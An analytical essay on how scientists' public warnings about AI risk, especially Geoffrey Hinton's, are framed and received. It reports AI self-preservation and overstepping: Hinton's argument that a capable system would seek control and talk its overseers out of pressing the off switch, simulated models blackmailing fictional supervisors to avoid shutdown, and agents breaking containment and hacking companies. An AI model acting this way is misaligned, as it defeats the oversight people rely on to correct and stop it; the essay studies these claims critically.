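# How scientists' public warnings about AI are received, and whether a simple remedy can be offered

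## What a public warning about AI consists of

In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, announced that he was leaving Google after more than a decade. He wanted to talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence without having to consider how his words affected the company. He told reporters that his age, 75, had also played a part. Hinton had spent his career on neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* includes the nickname that journalists have used for him ever since, and mentions that he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

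Two days after the New York Times published his reasons, Hinton told a conference audience that he was "sounding the alarm", but he had no solution to offer. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him as saying, "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push, but I don't." He asked people to get together and think hard about whether one existed. That same week he told Reuters that climate change has an obvious remedy, to stop burning carbon, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) also quotes him calling a pause in development "utterly unrealistic".

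Hinton warned that the danger from AI was real, and close enough that people ought to be working very hard on it already. He was sure enough of this to speak publicly without having a remedy to offer, though he did not claim to know that disaster was coming. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said in an interview for U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*.

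### The vocabulary

The danger Hinton had in mind is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. People could all survive such a catastrophe but never again decide what happens to them. Superintelligence is an AI system that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, though several companies say they are trying. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want, and the worry is that nobody knows how to do this reliably for a system more intelligent than its makers. P(doom), a half-joking term, is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

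Speakers also talk of an "AI takeover". Paul Christiano, an American safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defined it in a lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots" on Earth. In his scenario, anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Hinton argues that a computer program with no hunger or ambition could still seek control because of its subgoals, the intermediate steps a system sets itself on the way to the goal it was given. Suppose a company instructs a very capable system to raise next year's sales. The system will do better with a bigger budget, more computers, and no manager who has to approve each step. It will also do better if it stays switched on, since it can achieve nothing once turned off. The same subgoals would help it cure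 a disease or win an election. Control is therefore useful for almost any goal, and a good enough planner will find that out. Hinton added, in Brown's account, that such a system would need no robot body, because it could manipulate people into acting for it.

This argument assumes a system that plans well ahead and has not learned to accept correction, but it does not require malice or a survival instinct. Experts disagree about whether training will produce such a system. The argument was almost entirely theoretical in 2023, but by 2026 there was some behaviour to cite. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose systems) that violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked real companies. Other models tried to blackmail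 fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown. Researchers had set up the simulations in which the blackmail took place, so it is evidence that a model can act this way when the situation encourages it, but much weaker evidence of a general drive for power.

### Danger, likelihood, authority, ask

From here on, a "warning" means a public statement by a scientist or other insider that AI may cause grave harm. It has up to four parts: the danger claimed, how likely the speaker thinks it is, the authority the speaker claims, and what the speaker asks hearers to do. A hearer can accept some of these parts and reject others.

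The first component of a warning is the danger, and a single interview with Hinton may include several. He has talked about misinformation, mass unemployment, robot soldiers and machines that take over. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* repeats his podcast remark that people misusing AI account for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks". A journalist can therefore accurately report the same interview as a story about jobs or about extinction.

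A warning can include a numerical estimate of likelihood, but these numbers are harder to compare than they look. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). CBS News reported that he gave the same range for a different event, AI "eventually" taking control from humans. Loss of control should get the higher number, because it includes every extinction caused by a rogue system as well as cases where people survive. Hinton probably wouldn't defend the figure at that level of detail, since he called it a "wild guess", as Fortune reported.

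Time spans cause more trouble still. Christiano's figure in September 2026 was 15% for a catastrophic loss of control within three years. That sounds like Hinton's 10 to 20%. Spread Hinton's extinction figure evenly over its thirty years, though, and any three of them carry a risk of only

$$1-(1-0.10)^{1/10} \approx 1\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1-(1-0.20)^{1/10} \approx 2\%.$$

Christiano's estimate is around ten times as high on that basis, which is crude because nobody thinks the risk is the same every year and the two men were describing different events. Estimates also vary with the conditions assumed. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in November he gave roughly even odds if nobody intervenes and the laboratories build as fast as they can.

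Surveys have the same problem. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, told TVW that the median AI researcher in polling by AI Impacts sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

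A speaker's authority comes partly from prizes and inventions and partly from what the speaker has at stake. Hinton told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and that these would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He also said that he was an expert on the science and not on policy, so his Turing Award is a much stronger reason to listen to him on what neural networks might become than to prefer his choice of law. Speakers can also rely on another expert's authority. After hearing Christiano lecture in November 2026, Hinton repeated the claim that a takeover could come within 18 months, called it terrifying, and said he would pass it on to a group of government leaders that Friday. A minister who heard this warning from both men would still have only one expert's estimate, because Hinton was repeating Christiano's.

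The ask in a warning need not be a remedy, meaning a measure said to remove the danger or reduce it enough. Signatories of the open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, to give somebody time to design safety measures. They did not suppose that the pause itself would make AI safe. Hinton made a smaller request that spring, that people should think. By November 2026 he was asking for something concrete, a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

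### The one-sentence statement

The best-known warning contains hardly any request for action. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a statement of a single 22-word sentence. In it, the signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it should be for other dangers to whole societies, and they name pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

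The statement gives the danger in one word, "extinction", without explaining how or when it would come about. It gives no likelihood, and it compares the risk with two others only in how much priority they should get. The headline of the Center's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which the signatories had not said. Its only request is that reducing the risk "should be a global priority", and it doesn't specify whose priority this should be, what measures to take, or what should be given up for it.

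The one-sentence warning relies almost entirely on the authority of its signatories. They include Hinton and Bengio, the two people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Bengio had signed the call for a six-month pause in March, and Hinton thought any such pause unrealistic, yet both could sign this warning. So could Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company would have had to pause. A longer text with a specific request would very likely have lost some of these signatories.

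The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately brief. Its preamble, which is more than twice as long as the statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge, a situation in which experts who share a worry also know that the others share it. A list of names is enough for those purposes. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also called for guardrails, new institutions and global action, but those requests were his, not those of the several hundred signatories. Readers soon confused the two. That October, Fortune (2023) described the signatories as "calling for urgent regulation of AI" and then printed the one-sentence statement, which does not mention regulation.

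### Who is speaking

Hinton is the most famous of the people who warn about AI, especially since he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, are the two most cited computer scientists. Bengio wants a slowdown in the most advanced systems and also worries about who will hold the power they confer. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises the WIRED article in which he restated this position. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead MIRI, which holds, as Scher told TVW, that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong".

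Company heads also give warnings, above all Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warns about the technology his own firm sells. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, calls this odd in a business that has committed a trillion dollars to infrastructure. Hinton told her he was glad that Anthropic warns, but doubted its argument for carrying on anyway in case China gets there first.

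Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known sceptic. He thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same work, so the award is not a reason to believe one side over the other.

### The main warnings, March 2023 to November 2026

- **March 2023.** An open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems; by early May more than 27,000 people have signed, among them Bengio and Elon Musk.
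- **April 2023.** Leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, publish a letter calling for collaboration on AI's promise and risks.
- **May 2023.** Hinton leaves Google and begins his round of interviews.
- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety releases its one-sentence statement.
- **October 2023.** Hinton, on the television programme 60 Minutes, asks governments to commit to not building battlefield robots.
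- **June 2024.** Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for protection when they raise concerns in public.
- **October 2024.** Hinton and John Hopfield win the Nobel Prize in Physics, and both warn of profound risks, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, recalls.
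- **September 2025.** Yudkowsky and Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **October 2025.** Hinton, Bengio and many others sign a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met.
- **March 2026.** Unions, churches and campaign groups endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text on keeping people in charge of AI.
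- **Early September 2026.** An Anthropic researcher resigns and warns that the industry has not taken in the "civilizational stakes", as reported by Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*.
- **September 2026.** Amodei calls on the industry to slow the pace and offers a three-step plan, the first step of which Anthropic will take alone, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*.
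- **3 November 2026.** The Guardian publishes an interview in which Hinton predicts a major AI accident and asks for the drug-style regulator; Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* gives the date.
- **9–11 November 2026.** Christiano delivers the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and speaks of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", in the wording of BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).
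- **November 2026.** Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, writes that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people may lose control of it, a post covered in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.
- **20 November 2026.** Channel 4 News publishes Kennedy's interview, in which Hinton sees "a significant chance" that AI exterminates humanity.

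## How Geoffrey Hinton explains the danger

Hinton likes to start with how a neural network learns, and the rest of his case depends on it. When he appeared on American public radio in January 2025, the presenter, Meghna Chakrabarti, left human extinction until later in the programme so that listeners would first understand his work and take his predictions more seriously. She supposed that a modern system contained trillions of lines of code. In the transcript, WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, Hinton corrects her, explaining that programmers write a fairly small amount of code, which specifies how the network should learn. The trillions are connections between simulated neurons, and the network learns the strength of each one from data.

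An engineer therefore can't look up the line of code that makes a chatbot misbehave and rewrite it. Hinton drew the consequence in July 2025 in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview with the journalist Kate McCann and Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of British foreign intelligence. People's control over these systems, he said, is "much like the control we have over a child". Rewards and punishments help, and setting a good example matters more, but companies train chatbots on everything they can find on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. ("Everything" overstates it, since companies filter what they collect.)

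### From shared learning to the off switch

Hinton builds a four-step argument on this: copies of a system share what they learn, systems form subgoals, control is a useful subgoal, and a system more intelligent than people can talk them into acting for it. The early steps describe things engineers already do or observe, but by the end he is describing a machine that nobody has built.

A company can run the same network on thousands of computers and give each copy different data. Suppose there are $K$ copies, all starting with the same connection strengths $w$, and copy $k$ works out from its own data that the strengths should change by $\Delta_k$. The computers average these changes, and every copy moves to

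$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k .$$

Copies of an AI model can share what they learn by exchanging a number for every connection in their network, so each copy benefits from data it never processed. In 2023 Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something the moment one of them learned it. People have to share knowledge through sentences, which carry far less information. Written English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a sentence of a hundred letters passes on about a hundred bits.

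Companies do train large models this way, and no expert disputes it, but Hinton's inference from it is more debatable. *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, on the Austrian site news.at, covers a lecture and interview he gave in Vienna in October 2026. He recalled there that the sharing first made him suspect that a "much better form of intelligence" was emerging, one that might replace people. But the copies pool their learning during training. A chatbot that millions of people are using normally keeps its connection strengths fixed, so what one copy picks up in a conversation is not available to all the others. Fast sharing explains why these systems know so much more than any one person, but it doesn't show that they will reason better, let alone that they will want anything.

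In the podcast, Hinton explains subgoals with a more everyday example than the usual ones. A system given the goal of getting from Britain to North America will work out that it must first get to an airport. Current systems form subgoals like this all the time, and they often write out their plans in English that people can read, though Hinton would not be surprised if they came to think in a language of their own. Designers might also build in self-preservation on purpose. Hinton said that anyone who built a battle robot would want it to avoid destruction and to run away from a bigger robot.

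The step from planning a journey to seeking control is an inference. As evidence for it, Hinton told the podcast's hosts about one of the blackmail simulations, in which an AI read an engineer's emails and learned first that he was having an affair, then that he was about to replace it. Hinton didn't mention that researchers at Anthropic had invented the engineer and the affair, so a listener could easily have taken the story for a real event.

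McCann asked whether people couldn't just turn the AI off at the wall, which Hinton called "the obvious sensible question". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had proposed a big button for the purpose. Hinton argued that a system more intelligent than the people running it could convince whoever was in charge of the button that pressing it would be a disaster. He said it might also interfere with the machinery behind the button, since by then it would probably be allocating work in the data centres.

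To show that talk is enough, Hinton cited Donald Trump, who he said had managed to invade the Capitol without going there. The example is vivid but weak, because the crowd in January 2021 consisted of Trump's supporters, whereas the guard at an off switch would know in advance that the machine might try to persuade him. Hinton said in the same interview that AI was already about as persuasive as a person. Researchers can test that sort of claim by measuring whether people change their opinions or give money, but they can't test how a superintelligence would do against someone trained to refuse it, so the last step of Hinton's argument is the most speculative.

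### Mothers, tigers and aliens

Hinton often asks audiences how many examples they know of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. His own example is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution has made her unable to ignore its crying, so the baby gets its way.

Institutions suggest some answers to the question. In October 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that Trump understands "almost nothing" about AI (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*), yet Trump can give orders to agencies that employ people who understand a great deal about it. Voters dismiss governments full of experts, and shareholders dismiss managers. Hinton would presumably reply that the gap in intelligence between people is small and that other people enforce these arrangements. Both points are true. A fair version of his point is that nobody has experience of controlling something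 *far* more intelligent than themselves, so whether it can be done remains an open question.

Hinton spoke of AIs caring about people before he compared them to mothers. In the video interview that accompanies the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he hoped that people could keep AIs "caring much more about people than they care about themselves – unlike people", and added, "But maybe not." By 2026 he was calling for AIs to have maternal instincts. In Vienna he said that if an AI without the instinct escaped, people would be unable to control it, but superintelligent AIs that had it might be able to.

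Hinton's comparison of superintelligent AI to a mother works as a way to show that a gap in intelligence need not be fatal, but it works much less well as a picture of control. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where they live, what it eats and how to spend the household's money. If superintelligent mothers never let people grow up, people might be safe and comfortable, but it would still be an existential catastrophe. Hinton seems willing to accept something like this as the best outcome available, though listeners who hear the word "mother" may not notice that.

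The word also implies that AI is a being that can care. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), from Taiwan, reports that after Hinton made the proposal at a conference in New York, cognitive scientists disputed whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction. Hinton is impatient with people who think chatbots understand nothing. He told the podcast that "those people's day is over but they're not going away peacefully", and named the linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky. In that interview, though, he reversed the family roles, describing people as the parents and AI as the child they were bringing up badly.

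On the podcast, Hinton also compares people today to someone with "a really cute tiger cub as a pet", which is fine only if they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He uses the cub to separate ability from desire. He thinks any AI more intelligent than people will be able to wipe them out, so safety depends entirely on its not wanting to. But a tiger has a predator's instincts, and his argument about subgoals was meant to show that an AI without such instincts could still be dangerous. Someone who remembers only the tiger will come away imagining a malicious machine, which his argument does not require.

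Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that "we're creating alien beings" and that "we only have a couple of years to adapt to that." The phrase "alien beings" conveys that these systems are agents, that people have no experience of them, and that they are coming soon. He put it more gently to Kennedy in November, complaining that too little effort was going into working out "how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

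Aliens, however, would arrive whether anyone wanted them or not, while the companies building AI systems can decide to build them differently or more slowly. Aliens would also owe nothing to human culture, whereas chatbots learned nearly everything they know from what people have written. Hinton himself spent part of his Vienna lecture arguing that AI systems are similar to *Homo sapiens*. When Dearlove suggested to him earlier that no absolute line separates human experience from AI, he answered, "Exactly. There's no boundary." So when he calls AI "alien", he is probably thinking of the goals it may have. He can't mean that its way of thinking is foreign, because he believes it is much like ours.

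### A bus and two nuclear accidents

Someone told that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing "wouldn't get on the bus", Hinton said in the October interview. He was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that Hinton's estimate of the risk was "not grounded on science". The bus makes a sound point about decisions. A danger can be quite unlikely and still be a good enough reason to act. If the ride is worth $B$ and a crash would cost $L$, a passenger who faces a probability $p$ of crashing should board only when

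$$(1-p)\,B > p\,L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{B}{L} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A ride with a 10% chance of crashing is worth taking only if the benefit of a safe ride is more than a ninth of the harm a crash would do. When a crash would kill everyone on board, hardly any ride has a benefit that large.

The passenger in this example knows the risk, because people have counted crashes, and is free to walk instead. There is no such count for AI takeovers, and one person can't opt out of the risk, because a company that builds a dangerous system endangers everyone else too. Hinton himself accepts this. The year before, he had told the podcast that he saw no chance of stopping AI's development, because it has too many good uses, for instance in medicine. If he is right, the useful questions are who controls AI's development and how fast it proceeds.

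In the autumn of 2026, Hinton began comparing AI incidents to nuclear accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September he called this a "little Chernobyl", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act Before AI Becomes* (2026). By November he had downgraded it to Three Mile Island, the American power station where a reactor partly melted down in 1979 and released little radiation. He said the AI equivalent of Chernobyl was still to come, that year or the next, and might finally make people pay attention.

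Mediafax reports Hinton's examples: an AI-based attack that causes a massive power failure, or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. "We could recover from that," he said, and it would bring "them" to their senses. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), a Hungarian report of the interview, the Guardian asked whom he meant, and he answered world leaders, except Trump.

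Power stations are a better comparison for AI than atom bombs, which Hinton had rejected in the podcast because they are good only for blowing things up. People want what a power station produces, and have to decide how much risk to accept for it. The comparison also gives listeners something they can check. In October Hinton had insisted that he was not predicting anything specific, but three weeks later he made a forecast that will be clearly right or wrong by the end of 2027.

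Three Mile Island did not lead to Chernobyl, though pairing the two accidents suggests that a small disaster leads to a large one. The Soviet reactor had a different design and different faults, and it exploded seven years later in a country with its own rules. A power cut that criminals caused with the help of AI would also fit Hinton's description of the coming accident, but the public would learn little from it about whether AI systems are getting out of control.

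Nuclear engineers learned from both accidents, and Hinton hopes that governments will learn from the AI accident he predicts. That hope also conflicts with what he said about AI in the October interview: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." Both can be true if a recoverable accident comes first. His forecast is hopeful because it assumes that order, which his argument about subgoals does not guarantee.

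### Ten to twenty per cent

The figure that Huang objected to is Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Constantin gives the period as "the coming decades", which fits the thirty years he named in December 2024. The German site news.de, in the summary of *KI außer Kontrolle?*, has 10% within a single decade instead. That would be a much bigger claim. A risk of 10% in every decade adds up over three decades to

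$$1-(1-0.10)^3 \approx 27\%,$$

which is above the top of his range. Probably the site lost a plural somewhere.

Hinton has called the figure a guess, and news.at points out that statistics can't really determine it. Statisticians can estimate the risk of a bus crash from thousands of journeys, but humanity has never encountered a superintelligence. He gives the number anyway to show that extinction is a possibility to take seriously, and to express the belief that "we will probably be fine if we do the right thing". At the press interview in Vienna, he placed "reasonable people like me", who see a significant chance of extinction, between the deniers, who put it at zero, and the prophets of doom, who put it at 99%.

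So Hinton uses the number as a loose description, as he might use an adjective, and he doesn't seem to recalculate it. He gave the same number in October 2026 as in December 2024, although in between he had watched agents do things that, he said, people used to dismiss as science fiction. A month later, speaking to Channel 4, he said "a significant chance" instead of giving the number.

Huang is right that no body of data lies behind the estimate, but none lies behind an estimate of zero either. The figure can at least be compared with other things Hinton has said. Take the roughly even odds he gave for a race in which nobody intervenes, and let $q$ be the probability that nobody does. If both estimates refer to the same event, the danger in that case alone contributes $0.5q$ to the total, and the total can't exceed 20%:

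$$0.5\,q \le 0.20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \le 0.4 .$$

Hinton must therefore think governments or companies are more likely than not to do something substantial, though this isn't apparent from how he talks about politicians.

Hinton said both in Vienna and in his November interview with the Guardian that he is not a "doomer". He told the newspaper that AI could bring a "wonderful future", but also that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". He thinks people still have enough control to prevent the worst, provided governments and companies make a very large effort. Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea provoca un „Cernobîl* and Khaama Press both include this view, though Khaama Press says only that humanity "might" keep control. His denial is fair by his own definition of a doomer, which requires near-certainty, but people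 who use the word for anyone who talks about extinction in public will keep using it for him.

### Bad people, bad machines and bad distribution

Hinton separates the risks from people who misuse AI from the risk that, as Tom's Guide quotes him, AI gets "super smart" and realises that "it doesn't need us". The misuses he listed in Vienna were cyberattacks, engineered viruses and fake videos to swing elections. Some of these have already happened. He places an AI takeover, which would not require human misuse, in the future.

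The distinction matters to him because it affects how countries might cooperate. In the podcast he said that America and the Soviet Union had cooperated to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War, and that all countries could cooperate in the same way to prevent an AI takeover. They share an interest in doing so because no government would gain from a takeover. Their interests are less aligned on misuse, since a government that wants protection from cyberattacks may also be carrying some out.

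Unemployment fits neither category, although he mentions it in almost every interview. He gives the example of his niece, who answers letters for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, but it takes five now that a chatbot writes the draft, so the service needs a fifth as many people to do her job. Such a gain is welcome where demand has no limit, as in medical care, because patients would happily take five times as much of a doctor's attention. But nobody wants five times as many replies to letters. He told the Financial Times that he blames capitalism for the outcome, not AI.

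These dangers are harder to separate in practice than in an interview. A malicious person could deliberately release a system that then acts for itself. Hinton's answer to this in the podcast was that the richest developers should build benevolent AIs to keep the malicious ones in check. His forecast of a Chernobyl doesn't clearly separate the dangers either, because an ordinary gang of hackers with a very good chatbot might fulfil it.

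### What he says to whom

In 2023 Hinton spoke mainly as a scientist who had surprised himself. He told the Vienna audience that his leaving Google to speak freely was above all a good storyline for the media, since he had also wanted to retire, but that he really had become "quite afraid" that year. Google had a chatbot called PaLM that could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of real understanding. In the University of Toronto's interview he addressed young researchers, a small audience with the skills to respond to his appeal. He asked them to compare how many people were improving AI with how many were trying to stop it getting out of control, and to consider where they could make the most impact.

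On the radio in 2025, Hinton patiently explained how one neuron sends a "ping" to another and how much charge it delivers. He also talked about his father, a Stalinist entomologist whose children used to say he would have liked them more if they had six legs.

On 16 September 2026, Hinton spoke at a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders held for members of Congress from both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) names two other speakers, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Asked how long lawmakers had to set up safeguards, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He also said that AI was now designing better AI, and that "it is going to get out of control unless we do something".

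According to NDTV Profit, Hinton gave the deadline during the briefing. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, drawing on NBC News, reports in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) that he gave it that evening, after the briefing had ended, as does Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The later time is more likely, since SBS also has a photograph of him talking to reporters outside. Because the briefing was closed, the public knows only what the participants chose to repeat, and some of them made the danger sound more urgent. Senator Elizabeth Warren said after leaving that perhaps only the last few minutes remained to control agents that had begun to copy themselves.

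Almost everyone who attended was a Democrat. Hinton persuaded the one Republican, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, of the danger. Following the logic of the bus example, Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior and independent species would be worth taking seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a worldwide solution.

The deadline fits awkwardly with Hinton's other dates. In October he told the Guardian's readers they had "a couple of years" to adapt, and ten days later he told an audience in Vienna that ten years, perhaps a little less, was a good guess for superintelligence. These estimates are for different things, because a law has to be in force well before the thing it regulates exists. Still, he gave lawmakers the shortest time, and a politician who later hears the longest may feel misled.

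In the November interview with the Guardian, Hinton accused Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of understanding the risks but preferring the money. The documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* prompted the interview. According to iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, he tells its makers that he feels a duty to speak because his reputation has made him a spokesman and he has to risk all of it on this. With Kennedy, the Channel 4 interviewer, he returned to subgoals and explained how AI could cause human extinction without malice. A superintelligent system could easily get rid of us if it "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted".

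Yoshua Bengio makes a similar case more formally in his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He defines a potentially rogue AI, hypothesizes that machines can reach human-level intelligence and that a computer with human learning abilities would go on to surpass people, and derives his claims from these hypotheses. Readers who disagree can say which hypothesis they reject, which is harder to do with Hinton's tiger cub analogy.

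Bengio also uses a vehicle to explain the danger. When he launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, he asked readers to imagine driving their loved ones up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails. He gives no figure for the danger, and the family is already in the car, so the sensible response is to slow down, which is what he wants the companies to do. He and Hinton signed an open letter on 13 October 2026, the day Hinton's "alien beings" interview appeared. The signatories want an international organisation that would write standards for containing models with hacking abilities and keep a record of containment failures.

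## Whether an alarm needs a remedy

In May 2023 Hinton admitted that he had no "nice, simple solution" to push, and in the version of the remark that Daniel quotes, he added, "I'm not sure there is a solution." People who warn the public of a danger usually recommend a remedy, such as a vaccine or a law. Hinton offered only a warning and an appeal for help, so a listener could fairly wonder how to respond.

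His comparison with climate change, in the Reuters interview that Carrier Management, a trade site for insurers, republished, explains what he felt he was missing. If "you just stop burning carbon", he said, "eventually things will be okay". He could recommend nothing like that for AI. Hinton never set this out as a formal argument, but his remarks fit together into one:

1. A remedy worth pushing is a single known action that would be enough to remove the danger.
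2. Climate change has such a remedy, which is to stop burning carbon.
3. Nobody knows of such a remedy for AI.
4. An honest scientist can therefore only raise the alarm and ask other people to help look for one.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions Hinton didn't state. The first is that an alarm without a remedy does some good, or at least no harm. The second is that nothing between a complete remedy and a general appeal to think is worth asking for.

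### Stopping carbon and stopping AI

Governments have known the remedy for climate change for decades without carrying it out. They signed a United Nations convention on the problem in 1992, yet fossil fuels emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide in 2024 than in 1990. Part of the trouble is that "stop burning carbon" describes a result that no president or company can bring about directly. People have to decide what to do about power stations, steelworks and home boilers, and who pays to replace them, and climate politics consists almost entirely of arguments over those decisions. The remedy is also less complete than Hinton made it sound. If everyone stopped burning carbon tomorrow, temperatures would level off fairly soon but stay high for centuries.

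AI has a remedy of the same kind, which is to stop building it, because nobody can lose control of a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Brown reports that Hinton thought stopping might be the rational thing to do, but considered it naive to expect this while Google competes with Microsoft and the United States with China. Hinton told CNN that if America stopped, "China wouldn't".

So his objection to stopping AI was that people won't do it. People haven't stopped carbon emissions either, for much the same reasons, but he didn't hold that against the climate remedy. He judged the climate remedy by whether it would work if everyone adopted it, and the AI remedy by whether anyone would adopt it. If both dangers are judged by the same test, whichever it is, most of the contrast disappears.

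The same confusion affects his verdict that a six-month pause was "utterly unrealistic". That is a forecast about politics, and it leaves open whether a pause would help if it happened. There is no point in campaigning for a measure that wouldn't work. But if it would work and everyone expects everyone else to refuse, a famous scientist can make it slightly more realistic by backing it or slightly less so by dismissing it.

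Some of Hinton's contrast does survive. Every tonne of carbon left in the ground prevents a little warming, whatever other countries do. A company that stops building AI may prevent nothing if a rival finishes the same system a few months later. The difference is one of degree, though. Suppose that $n$ companies each run an independent risk $p$ of causing a catastrophe, so that the total risk is

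$$R = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

Suppose five companies each run a 10% risk, which makes $R$ 41%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If one company drops out, $R$ falls to 34%. But its customers and engineers may move to the other four, and if those companies speed up until each runs a risk of a little over 12%, $R$ is back at 41%. Factories that move abroad to escape a carbon tax weaken climate policy in the same way.

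A simple remedy can succeed when it is cheap. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The remedy was to stop making them. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, which was easier because manufacturers could develop substitutes and hardly anyone cared which gas was in the refrigerator. AI is much more like fossil fuels than like CFCs, because a great deal of money and many useful products depend on it.

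The remedy Hinton lacked in 2023 was a way to keep building more capable AI safely. The fair climate comparison is with a way to keep burning coal without warming the planet, and nobody has a simple way to do that either.

### Asking for something smaller

Hinton did ask for something besides thought that spring. On 5 May he tweeted that he wanted AI development to continue, but with "comparable resources" going into making it safe, as Daniel also reports. This was a request that offered no remedy. A company board or research funder could act on it immediately, outsiders could check the budget, and nobody would need to know in advance what the safety researchers would find. The request is also large if taken literally, since "comparable" suggests close to half of the total.

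His appeal for people to "get together" was much vaguer about who should do what. He told Reuters that technology leaders understood AI best, that politicians had to be involved, and that "we all have to think about it". He said he was hopeful about cooperation because everyone is "in the same boat". But a nurse who heard this on the radio could not have known whether she was one of the people he meant or, if so, where to go.

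The signatories of the open letter in March made a definite request, and the laboratories didn't grant it and carried on training. But a committee of European Union lawmakers responded to the letter by calling on President Biden to convene a global summit on AI with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A definite request gives officials something to respond to, and if they refuse it, they may offer something else instead.

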